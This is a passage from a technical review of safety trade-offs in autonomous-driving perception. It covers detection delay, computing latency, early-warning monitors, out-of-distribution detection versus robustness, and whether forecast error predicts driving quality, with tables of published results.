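For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance d apart, I = d²/2. The distant pedestrian therefore supplies 0.5 units of information per frame. If the car may have one false alarm an hour, γ is 36,000 and log γ is 10.5, so the delay is about 21 frames. That is 2.1 seconds, or 42 metres at 20 m/s. The table gives the same calculation for pedestrians who are easier to see (the approximation is rough for the shortest delays):

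| Distance between centres | Information per frame | Delay at one false alarm an hour | Delay at one false alarm in 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds 4.6 to log γ. This adds a short delay when each frame carries a lot of information and a long one when it carries little. Doubling the distance between the centres cuts the delay to a quarter. Engineers who want both few false alarms and a fast reaction therefore gain more from a better detector or sensor than from adjusting h.

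These figures assume independent frames, so shadows are a problem for CUSUM as well. A shadow that scores 1.6 in ten frames in a row adds 1.1 each time and brings W to 11, above the threshold for one false alarm an hour. To avoid this, the calculation of ℓ has to account for earlier frames, so that a frame that mostly repeats the last one adds little. For the same reason, doubling a camera's frame rate doesn't double the information it supplies per second. Engineers also rarely know f₁ well, since it differs between a pedestrian in daylight and one in the rain at night.

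### Computing delay

Even a single frame takes time to process. Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 m/s and the detector needs 0.2 seconds per frame. By the time the detector reports the cyclist's position, the cyclist has moved another metre, however well the bounding box fitted the image.

In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Li, Wang and Ramanan tested detectors by comparing the true positions of objects at every moment with the latest output the detector had finished. On driving video at 30 frames a second, an accurate but slow detector had an average precision of 38.0 in the usual test, which ignores processing time, but only 6.2 in theirs. Very fast detectors also did badly because they were too inaccurate. The best compromise was a medium-sized network running on images at half resolution.

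The researchers raised the score to 17.8 on one graphics processor by tracking objects and forecasting where each would be when the output was needed. They also found that a detector can sometimes do better by waiting for a new frame than by immediately processing an old one.

Later work built the forecast into the detector. In *Real-Time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a network to output the next frame's boxes and gained 4.9 points over a strong baseline. *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023) reached 43.3 on the same dataset. Much of the improvement since 2020 probably comes from better detectors and faster hardware, which directly reduce the conflict between accuracy and speed.

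Streaming scores measure how well boxes fit, and a badly placed box doesn't always lead to a collision. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, proposed a model that connects detection to collisions for a robot arm working beside a person. Let r be the detector's recall, T its processing time per frame and v the speed at which the arm and the person's hand approach each other. Let L be the distance they can still travel before it is too late to react. The detector can finish

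m = L / (v × T) frames, rounded down,

and a collision happens if it misses the hand in all of them, which has probability (1 − r)^m.

They applied the model to three versions of YOLOv7, a widely used object detector. "Critical collision probability" is the average over dangerous situations, in which the hand is close for the speed of approach:

| Detector | Time per frame | Recall | Critical collision probability |
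| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv7-W6 | 30 ms | 89.0% | 0.461 |
| YOLOv7-E6 | 41 ms | 89.9% | 0.511 |
| YOLOv7-D6 | 49 ms | 90.4% | 0.551 |

D6, the most accurate detector, comes out as the most dangerous because it is slower. With 10 centimetres left before a collision at 1 m/s, for example, W6 can process three frames and D6 only two. The chance of missing the hand in every frame is about 0.13% for W6 and 0.92% for D6. If there is no time to process even one frame, the model gives a collision probability of 1, and this happens more often with a slower detector.

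The model also includes detection quality, measured as the distance between the box and the real hand. For a hand with a radius of 10 centimetres, the box would be off by about 8 millimetres in each direction with W6 and 7 with D6. This 1-millimetre gain is small compared with the 18 millimetres that the hand and arm travel at 1 m/s during D6's extra processing time.

Zhang and colleagues also made D6 faster by running it only on the part of the image where the object had last appeared. This cut its time per frame by 27% and reduced recall by about one percentage point. The critical collision probability fell from 0.551 to 0.489.

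These collision probabilities are calculated, and the recall figures come from ordinary tracking videos. The model assumes misses in different frames are independent. A detector that has missed a hand twice because the hand was in an odd position will probably miss it a third time, so the model overestimates the value of extra frames. It also does not penalize false alarms.

A slower network can give better control than a faster one if it is more accurate. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues simulated a small racing car that had to stop. A small network on the car took 0.02 seconds but had an error rate of 43%. A larger network on a remote server had an error rate of 21% but took 0.1 seconds, plus 0.1 seconds to send data back and forth. The car's average deviation from the ideal speed, on a relative scale, was 113.6 with the fast network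 and 41.0 with the slow one. It fell to 27.4 when the controller combined both.

In other tests, Xu and colleagues made the two networks' errors more similar. The slow network alone did slightly better than the combination when its delay was 0.02 seconds, and much worse when its delay was 0.04 seconds. Which network is better therefore depends on how inaccurate the fast one is and how quickly the situation changes. Average delay isn't enough to choose between them, because processing times vary and occasionally far exceed the average. A long delay matters much more during a sharp manoeuvre than on a straight, empty road.

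Simulators can hide computing delay entirely. In *AutoAgent0*, when the software rejects all the proposed paths, it asks a language model to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator pauses until the answer arrives. The median wait was 4.2 seconds, in which a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. The simulator also paused for ordinary planning, which took a median of 0.4 seconds, although the car made a new plan every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during such delays on a real road.

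In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how delayed sensor data affected a simulated tenth-scale car in 2,000 scenarios with crossing traffic. With no delay, the car had 309 collisions that timely braking could still have avoided. A delay of 50 milliseconds raised the number to 578, and a delay of 100 milliseconds raised it to 969. Random noise left it almost the same, at 289, and losing 5% of the measurements raised it only to 334. The controller's model of the car included no delay, so a controller that corrected for old data would probably have done better. But the comparison suggests that slightly inaccurate data can be much less harmful than accurate data that arrive late.

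### How early to warn

A warning has to come early enough for the car or driver to act on it. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop, and a human driver who has to take over needs several seconds more. Forecasting further ahead gives the car or driver more time to react but makes the forecast less certain.

Suppose a monitor forecasts that a cyclist will pass the car with 2 metres to spare, and that the forecast error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation grows by half a metre for each second of warning. The monitor estimates a 0.003% chance of a collision one second ahead and a 9% chance three seconds ahead. If it warns at 5%, it would therefore raise a false alarm at three seconds but not at one.

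In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) studied monitors that forecast a safety measure directly. They tested them on an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a simulated car keeping to its lane, both of which had to stay within 5 metres of a centre line. The safety measure is the distance from the line minus 5 metres, so zero or more is a violation. The monitor uses recent values of the measure, the network's outputs and conditions such as the weather to forecast a range of possible values for each coming second. It raises an alarm if the upper end of the range is zero or more, so it would do so for an upper end of +0.2 metres even if the most likely value were −1.5. Forecasting further ahead usually widens the range, which brings earlier warnings but also more false ones.

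In a comparison of four forecasting networks over several horizons, the most accurate forecasts of violations came from the Temporal Fusion Transformer at the shortest horizon, which equalled the minimum reaction time. For both systems this was three seconds, the time allowed for a person to take over at 30 mph (48 km/h). The result supports making the horizon only as long as the time needed to react.

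Sharifi and colleagues scored the upper end of the range with a penalty that, at the 97.5% level, is 39 times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's normalised error was 0.003 for the aircraft's distance from the line and 0.065 for the car's. The driving dataset was less than 1% the size of the aircraft dataset, which may explain much of the gap. The accuracy of such a monitor at a given horizon therefore also depends on how much data its designers have.

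Chahine and colleagues tested an alarm that depends less on forecasting a collision far ahead. Their simulated car used model-predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly calculates the plan that best meets its objectives while keeping a set distance from other vehicles. The calculation also yields a multiplier for each distance limit, which measures how much better the plan could meet those objectives if the limit were slightly looser. They added up the multipliers over the next 1.1 seconds, giving later steps less weight, and called the total "dual stress". It rises when a collision is hard to avoid, and computing it requires no second optimisation.

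Dual stress depends on whether the neighbouring lane is free, not only on distance. In each of six pairs of simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the car in exactly the same way, but the neighbouring lane was free in one simulation and blocked in the other. Stress stayed at zero when the lane was free and rose to about 14, enough to trigger an alarm, when it was blocked.

The stress alarm was compared with a set of 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. The stress alarm and every detector were tuned to allow false alarms in at most 10% of harmless training scenarios. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking could avoid the collision. Of the 309 avoidable collisions, the stress alarm gave timely warning of 213, and the 15 detectors together gave timely warning of 146. These totals include 85 collisions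 for which only the stress alarm was timely and 18 for which only the detectors were. Neither gave timely warning of the remaining 78, but in those cases the earlier alarm typically came only 0.05 seconds after the last moment for braking.

The stress alarm caught more collisions than the 15 detectors when the car needed less than about 0.45 seconds of warning, and fewer when it needed much more than half a second. In a separate test at an intersection, the alarm gave no advance warning of vehicles crossing faster than about 2 m/s, while the distance-based detectors warned almost 4 seconds ahead. But all the other vehicles moved at constant speed, which made long-range forecasts unusually easy. Early distance-based warnings would be less reliable on a real street, where road users turn and brake.

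Chahine and colleagues then re-ran the 85 scenarios that only the stress alarm had caught, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them. They did not run a control with the same braking at times without an alarm, so they say the result can't be credited to the alarm rather than to braking itself. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, so stopping at some other moment might have let them pass too.

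The high success rate is also less surprising because all 85 alarms came, by definition, before the calculated last moment for braking. The test mainly confirms that this calculation still holds when the simulation includes tyre slip and slow steering. The re-run left out harmless scenarios that triggered false alarms, where a sudden stop could put the car in the path of crossing traffic.

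## Training for accuracy, robustness and recognition of unfamiliar inputs

Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on pictures taken in clear weather, and a car then uses it in fog. The car encounters a woman crossing the road and, later, a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. Neither looks much like the training data. The network should still classify the woman confidently as a pedestrian, but the mattress should get low confidence in every category used in training, so that the car can treat it as unfamiliar. Training that lowers the network's confidence on strange objects can also lower its confidence on ordinary objects in bad weather.

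Most measurements of this conflict come from image classifiers, which assign a whole picture to one of K known classes. A car's detector also has to find the objects in the picture, so the percentages don't apply directly to driving.

### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar objects, so nothing in it stops a network from assigning them to a known class with high confidence. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed adding some. Engineers collect pictures that belong to none of the known classes, called outliers, and train the network to minimise

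loss = (average of −log F_y(x) over familiar images) + λ × (average of L_out(x̃) over outliers).

Here F_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k, y is the correct class, and λ is the weight of the second goal. The outlier loss is

L_out(x̃) = −(1/K) × Σ log F_k(x̃),

which is smallest, at log K, when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for an even output and 4.15 for an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. Training therefore flattens the output on outliers, and a low top probability becomes a sign that an object is unfamiliar.

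Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with shrunken ImageNet photographs as the outliers. Six other collections, including house numbers and textures, provided the unfamiliar test images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ordinary network also accepted 42.0% of the unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure cut this to 6.6%.

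Accuracy on clean familiar images was 96.1% with ordinary training and 96.0% with outlier exposure. When the researchers added slight random noise to the same images, accuracy was 87.4% with ordinary training but only 72.6% with outlier exposure. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy and OOD detection would have missed this loss of about 15 points.

In a separate test they varied the weight λ:

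| Weight λ | Errors on noisy images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

The smallest weight, 0.0005, brings most of the benefit with less than half of the added error. Raising the weight to 0.5 adds another 5 points of error and lowers the share of wrongly accepted images by only 3 more points. The total increase in error in this test is 9 points rather than 15, although the paper reports the same settings. Accuracy under noise varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 4 points for outlier exposure, so the 15-point figure is approximate.

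The loss of accuracy also depends on how the image changes. Over 15 kinds of alteration, the average error rate rose from 23.6% to 32.4%. In simulated fog it rose only from 9.6% to 11.4%, but for images blurred as if by frosted glass it rose from 42.4% to 82.0%. With larger photographs in 200 classes, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points under noise. It also helped much less there, as the share of unfamiliar images that were accepted fell only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

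### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang and colleagues call this conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and offer a theorem to explain it. Their inequality can be written as

G ≥ C − (average of √(2 × (L_out − log K)) over unfamiliar images) − 2d.

- G is the average loss, −log F_y(x), on altered familiar images such as the woman in fog. A higher G means that the network gives less probability to the correct class.
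- L_out − log K measures how far the output on an unfamiliar image is from even. It is zero when every class gets the same probability.
- d measures how differently networks can treat the two kinds of image. Take any two networks of the same design and measure how much their outputs disagree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average this over the altered familiar images, subtract the average over the unfamiliar ones, and d is the largest difference that any pair can produce.
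- C is a constant that depends on the data and the network design but not on the training.

The proof goes as follows:

1. If L_out is close to log K, the outputs on unfamiliar images are close to even.
2. If d is small, the outputs on altered familiar images must then be close to even as well.
3. An even output is far from the correct label, so G must be high.

Better training on outliers shrinks the middle term, which raises the lower bound on G. The theorem is too weak to rule out a network that is good at both tasks.

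One weakness of the theorem is that it bounds the loss rather than the number of errors. According to the proof, C can be at most 0.8 when there are ten classes and every image has one certain label. A network that gave 45% to the correct class and about 6% to each of the others for every image would have a loss of 0.8 and make no errors. Even the strongest version of the bound is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy in fog, so the theorem can't explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, though it may explain why confidence falls.

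The other weakness is the assumption that d is small. An ideal network would be certain and correct about the woman in fog and give an even output for the mattress, while a useless network would give an even output for everything. With ten classes, the two disagree by 0.9 on foggy familiar images and by 0 on unfamiliar ones, so d is at least 0.9. The floor under G is then at most 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is no constraint because the loss is never negative. Assuming a small d therefore comes close to assuming that no network of this design could both classify foggy familiar images and detect unfamiliar ones.

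Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that some unfamiliar objects closely resemble familiar ones. They show example images but don't estimate d. The argument is sound for such lookalikes, because a network that can't distinguish a known breed of dog in fog from an unknown animal has to respond to both in the same way. A mattress and a pedestrian are easier to tell apart, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better network for them.

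Another common method, energy training, has a similar side effect. The energy of an image is −log Σ exp(f_k), where f_k is the network's raw score for class k. Training raises the energy of outliers by lowering their scores, the highest most of all, which flattens the output. On altered CIFAR-10 images, energy training raised the average entropy, a measure of how even the output is, from 0.11 to 1.05, out of a maximum of 2.30. With a different set of outliers, the entropy rose only to 0.14 but accuracy under noise still fell by almost 4 points, so flatter outputs can't fully explain the drop.

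Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, had already looked for reasons why outliers disturb the learning of ordinary classes. They found three:

- **Contradictory training signals.** If the network gives an outlier a 2% chance of being a dog, the target of 10% for each of ten classes pushes that probability up. The network is then learning to see more of a dog in something that isn't one.
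- **A poor measure of familiarity.** A class score depends on how far an image lies from a dividing line between classes, not on how close it is to typical members of the class. An outlier far out on the "dog" side can score higher than an ordinary dog.
- **Mixing.** Training drags the network's internal representations of outliers towards the space between the known classes. On the way they can mix with those of familiar images, and the network then has to give opposite outputs for similar representations.

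Mixing seems the most relevant to fog and noise, since an altered image is more likely to lie near the edge of its class. Wu and colleagues did not test this, because they were concerned with accuracy on ordinary images. Their own method scores each class by an image's distance from the class centre and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. They report that it raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 96.4%, from 95.1% when training without outliers.

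In *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022) argue that putting all outliers in one class doesn't solve the problem either, because a familiar image lying between two very different outliers can end up in that class. They propose working out the training targets for outliers from the data instead of setting them by hand, and report gains in both classification and OOD detection.

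### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

A network's predictions can be uncertain for different reasons. A blurred picture that might show either a cat or a dog, both of which are in the training data, causes what Zhang and colleagues call "data uncertainty". A picture of a mattress, which is unlike anything in the training data, causes "distributional uncertainty". Outlier exposure raises both because it works only through the class probabilities. Their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), raises only distributional uncertainty.

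The network produces a positive number α_k for each class, and the probability of class k is α_k divided by the total. With three classes, the numbers 90, 5 and 5 give the first class a probability of 90%, and so do 18, 1 and 1, but the total is 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. In the underlying statistical model, a Dirichlet distribution, a larger total means less uncertainty about the probabilities. The standard deviation of the 90% is about 3 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 7 when it is 20. A low total can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar, even when the predicted probabilities are the same.

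DUL starts with a network that has already learned the known classes and trains it further with three goals. It should still classify familiar images correctly. Its distributional uncertainty on outliers should rise by a set margin. And its class probabilities on outliers should stay where they were, which removes the pressure towards an even output. The researchers also added this last goal to the two older methods, with these results on CIFAR-10:

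| Further training | Accuracy on noisy images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure, probabilities held | 87.4% | 29.6% |
| Energy training | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Energy training, probabilities held | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% |

The comparison between the two older methods is better evidence for the dilemma than the theorem is. Holding the probabilities fixed restored the accuracy of both methods. It also removed most of outlier exposure's gain in OOD detection, because that method relies only on the probabilities. Energy training kept most of its gain, because adding the same number to every class score changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the network can still adjust the energy. Much of the conflict therefore comes from using one output for both classification and OOD detection.

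DUL also avoided the loss on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Its accuracy under noise was 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for the ordinary network, and the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 74.6% to 12.5%. Another method, POEM, accepted only 9.9%, but its accuracy under noise was 42.2%. On the larger photographs, the extra training brought only a small improvement: DUL accepted 49.1% of unfamiliar images, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary network with a better way of reading its scores.

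DUL preserves robustness without improving it. Its average error rate on CIFAR-10 across the 15 kinds of alteration was 23.7%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. DUL also needs a suitable set of outliers. With another set, it accepted 23.3% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100, nearly twice the share it accepted with the original set.

Adding noise to familiar images raised DUL's distributional uncertainty, the quantity meant to mark unfamiliar objects. In fog, a car's network might recognise the woman correctly, but a monitor that relied on this quantity could still reject the answer. The OOD detection tests can't measure how often this would happen, because they compare unfamiliar images only with clean familiar ones.

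### Raising several measures together

Training without outliers can also improve one safety measure while worsening another. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, found that on CIFAR-100 Mixup cut calibration error from 31.2 to 13.0 but reduced the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images from 77.7% to 71.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that methods that soften training labels make unfamiliar images harder to recognise because they lower the network's confidence on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, which narrows the gap in confidence between them.

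PixMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, improved both measures, with a calibration error of 8.1 and an AUROC of 89.3%. It mixes each training image with intricate pictures that belong to no class and keeps the original label. The pictures are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 "feature visualisations", synthetic images that strongly activate parts of a network. Mixing takes up to four rounds, and each round adds or multiplies in either one of these pictures or a modified copy of the training image.

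They compared PixMix with seven other training methods on CIFAR-10. Lower is better in every column except the last:

| Method | Clean error | Error on altered images | Flip rate | Error under attack | Calibration error | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 4.4 | 26.4 | 3.4 | 91.3 | 22.7 | 91.9 |
| Cutout | 3.6 | 25.9 | 3.7 | 96.0 | 17.8 | 91.4 |
| Mixup | 4.2 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 93.3 | 12.1 | 88.2 |
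| CutMix | 4.0 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 92.1 | 18.6 | 92.0 |
| AutoAugment | 3.9 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 95.1 | 14.8 | 93.2 |
| AugMix | 4.3 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 86.8 | 9.4 | 89.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.6 | 25.1 | 3.4 | 92.9 | 13.0 | 98.4 |
| PixMix | 4.2 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 97.0 |

The flip rate is how often the answer changes between neighbouring frames as an image gradually shifts. "Under attack" means software has slightly altered the pixels to cause a wrong answer.

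On the five safety measures, which exclude clean error, the Pareto front contains only PixMix and outlier exposure. PixMix is at least as good as each of the other six methods on every measure and better on most. Outlier exposure is on the front because its AUROC is higher. If clean error is included, Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment are also on the front, since all three make fewer errors than PixMix on clean images. Because the front does not depend on the size of such differences, CutMix is included for a clean error only 0.2 points lower than PixMix's, although its error on altered images is almost three times as high.

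Outlier exposure evidently does not always cause the loss of robustness that the sensitive-robust dilemma describes. In the table, it had a slightly lower error rate than the baseline on altered images, 25.1% compared with 26.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the error rate by almost 9 points over 15 kinds of alteration. The two teams used different outliers and networks of different widths, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Engineers therefore have to measure the effect for their own outliers and network.

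PixMix's error rate of 82.1% under attack is the best in the table, but it still means that most attacks succeed. Its improvement in recognising unfamiliar images came partly from easy tests. In one experiment, where the familiar images were photographs of places, PixMix raised the average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%. It reached 100% on random noise and computer-generated blobs, but went only from 61.5% to 62.3% on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of place. Unfamiliar objects on a road are probably more like those photographs than like random noise.

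### The cost of resisting attacks

Adversarial training targets deliberate attacks directly. For each training image, software searches for the small alteration δ that does the most damage, and the network then trains on the altered image:

loss = average over training images of (the largest −log F_y(x + δ) for any δ within a set limit).

The limit can apply to each pixel separately or to the alteration as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

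| Measure | Ordinary training | Limit on each pixel | Limit on the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean error | 23.9% | 45.5% | 37.2% |
| Error score on altered images | 78.2 | 92.6 | 85.5 |
| Flip-rate score | 58.0 | 38.5 | 29.2 |
| Calibration error, clean images | 5.6 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar images | 79.7% | 69.8% | 78.9% |

Clean accuracy fell by 13 to 22 points, and the networks also did worse on images altered by noise, blur and weather. Training a network to withstand the worst small changes to its pixels evidently doesn't prepare it for conditions such as fog. The answers did become steadier. With simulated snow, the flip rate fell from 63 to about 15, but with changing brightness it rose from 62 to 80 under the per-pixel limit. The researchers did not report how well the ImageNet networks resisted attacks, which is the main benefit of this training.

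A simple example shows how making a network robust can lower its accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose the outline of an object identifies it correctly in 90% of images, and a faint texture identifies it in 99%, but an attacker can reverse the texture without visibly changing the image. A network that relies on the texture is right 99% of the time in ordinary use but almost never under attack, while one that relies on the outline is right 90% of the time in both cases. If these are the only clues, no training method can achieve both 99% accuracy in ordinary use and 90% under attack. Real photographs contain more clues, and people usually give the same answer before and after such an attack, so it is possible to be accurate in both cases, even if present networks aren't.

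### Accuracy and OOD detection in newer networks

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the common assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The study used 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture and the same ImageNet training images, so they differed mainly in training method. The researchers ran 21 OOD detectors on each network, none of which requires retraining it, and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from close relatives of the known classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

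OOD detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation was 0.38 in this range and −0.082 above it. The correlation over all the networks was 0.04, which does not show this difference.

The rise is much better established than the fall. The rank correlation for the fall is −0.082, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. Krumpl and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001, but a correlation that weak among a few dozen networks would not be statistically significant. They presumably counted every combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation, although combinations that share a network are not independent. The safer conclusion is that OOD detection stops improving once accuracy passes the baseline.

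Most of the networks below the baseline had undergone adversarial training. A comparison from January 2026 therefore still shows the loss of accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2021. But its adversarial training methods date from 2018 and 2020, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the best current methods would lose.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline above the baseline to training methods that strongly restrain a network, such as Mixup and CutMix. These methods compress the network's internal representations and narrow the range of its highest scores, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Among the detectors, ReAct, which clips unusually high activity inside the network, and SCALE, which rescales that activity, declined clearly because newer training methods change the patterns these detectors rely on. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers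 of the network, and GEN, which uses the output probabilities, hardly declined, and KLM did not decline at all.

SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, 5.2 compared with 6.5 for GRAM. SCALE may be a good choice for an engineer who knows how the network was trained and can test the detector on it, but GRAM is safer if the engineer expects the training method to change.

Choosing a detector involves another trade-off, between recognising unfamiliar images and catching mistakes on familiar ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling apart three pairs of groups:

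| Detector | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM recognises unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network has classified the familiar ones correctly, so its score is no better than chance at identifying which familiar images the network got wrong. The network's highest class probability is good at identifying those errors, but it often fails to distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the purpose of a monitor is to catch wrong outputs, as Ferreira and colleagues argue, GRAM's inability to identify misclassified familiar images is a serious weakness, and a car may need both kinds of score.

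Earlier studies found that accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection rise together. As Krumpl and colleagues recount, Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues compared many different architectures, so a more capable architecture could have improved both. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied networks trained on wrongly labelled images, whose accuracy fell in the low range where detection improves with accuracy. Wang and colleagues reported that detection worsens as accuracy rises, but they studied a narrow set of networks that did not capture the improvement at low accuracy.

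Training methods that raise accuracy above the baseline don't always harm OOD detection. In the ImageNet tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mixup reduced clean error by 1.2 points and lowered the AUROC from 79.7% to 72.2%. AutoAugment, which searches for the most useful ways to modify training images, reduced clean error by 1.5 points and raised the AUROC to 84.4%. Engineers who adopt a new training method for its accuracy therefore need to retest their OOD detector on the resulting network. Retesting is even more important after a change of architecture, since Krumpl and colleagues have so far made only a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

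## Forecast accuracy against driving performance

Researchers usually rank forecasters by displacement error (ADE or FDE). A forecaster with a smaller average error can still cause worse driving, because most errors don't change the car's plan, while a few affect whether it brakes.

### How a smaller error can lead to a worse plan

Suppose two forecasters estimate positions one, two and three seconds ahead in two scenes. In one scene, a car in the next lane of a motorway is pulling ahead. In the other, a cyclist swerves around a parked van and moves 0.4, 1.0 and then 1.6 metres sideways, towards the automated car's path. Forecaster A predicts the motorway car's positions almost correctly but has the cyclist riding straight on. Forecaster B places the motorway car too far ahead but predicts the swerve, slightly overestimating it.

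| Forecaster | Errors for the motorway car | ADE | Errors for the cyclist | ADE | Average of both scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m |
| B | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 1.25 m |

A's average error is less than half of B's, but B's large error on the motorway doesn't affect the plan, because the other car is in a different lane and moving away. A forecasts that the cyclist will ride straight on, which would leave 1.5 metres between her and the automated car, so the planner keeps its speed. She then moves 1.6 metres towards the car's path, enough to close the gap. With B's forecast, the planner slows the car down behind her. Ordinary scenes are also far more common than swerving cyclists, which widens A's lead in average error. In a collection with 99 motorway scenes for every cyclist scene,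 A's average error would be 0.21 metres and B's 1.99.

Many forecasters output several possible paths with a probability for each, and benchmarks commonly count only the error of the most accurate of six paths. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to a cyclist riding straight on and 10% to a swerve, and the cyclist swerves almost exactly along the predicted path. The forecaster's error is close to zero, but a planner that uses only the most probable path will drive on as if the cyclist were going straight.

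Other road users also react to what the car does. Suppose the car could merge in front of a van. If the forecaster predicts that the van will yield, the car merges and the van brakes. If it predicts that the van will keep going, the car waits and the van keeps going. Either forecast can come true, but a recording contains only one outcome, so scoring against it marks the other forecast as wrong. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference between recorded and real traffic the "dynamics gap". *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) recommends forecasts that depend on the car's own plan, which here would give one path for the van if the car merges and another if it waits.

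### No correlation, a mismatch or a trade-off

The claim that displacement error doesn't predict good driving can mean several things. Displacement error and driving performance may be uncorrelated. There may be a mismatch, in which accuracy matters but displacement error measures it badly. Or there may be a true trade-off, in which a more accurate forecast makes the driving worse. Engineers can fix a mismatch by changing the measure or the test, but if the trade-off is real, they have to choose a balance between forecast accuracy and driving performance.

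An early study by Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving quality, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, the method with the best open-loop result drove poorly in closed loop.

Tran and colleagues tested ten forecasters, from simple extrapolation to large neural networks, with two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic. Their driving score combined the share of time the car spent within a metre of another road user, its average speed, and how smoothly it accelerated and braked. The forecasters' errors on recorded data did not correlate strongly with this score, but their errors during the simulated drives did. This points to a mismatch between the recorded situations and those each car had helped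 to create, where accuracy evidently mattered. The forecasters' running time explained part of the remaining disagreement between forecast accuracy and driving score.

Easy recordings may have added to the problem. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes involve trivial straight driving. AD-MLP, a network with no perception, performs exceptionally well on nuScenes. But on Bench2Drive, a more demanding benchmark, it has the largest path error in the paper's comparison (3.64 metres) and the lowest driving score (18.05 out of 100).

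### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues collected published results for end-to-end driving systems. The path error in these results measures how much the car's planned path differs from an expert driver's, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts for other road users are.

The driving scores come from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where traffic reacts to the car. The score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

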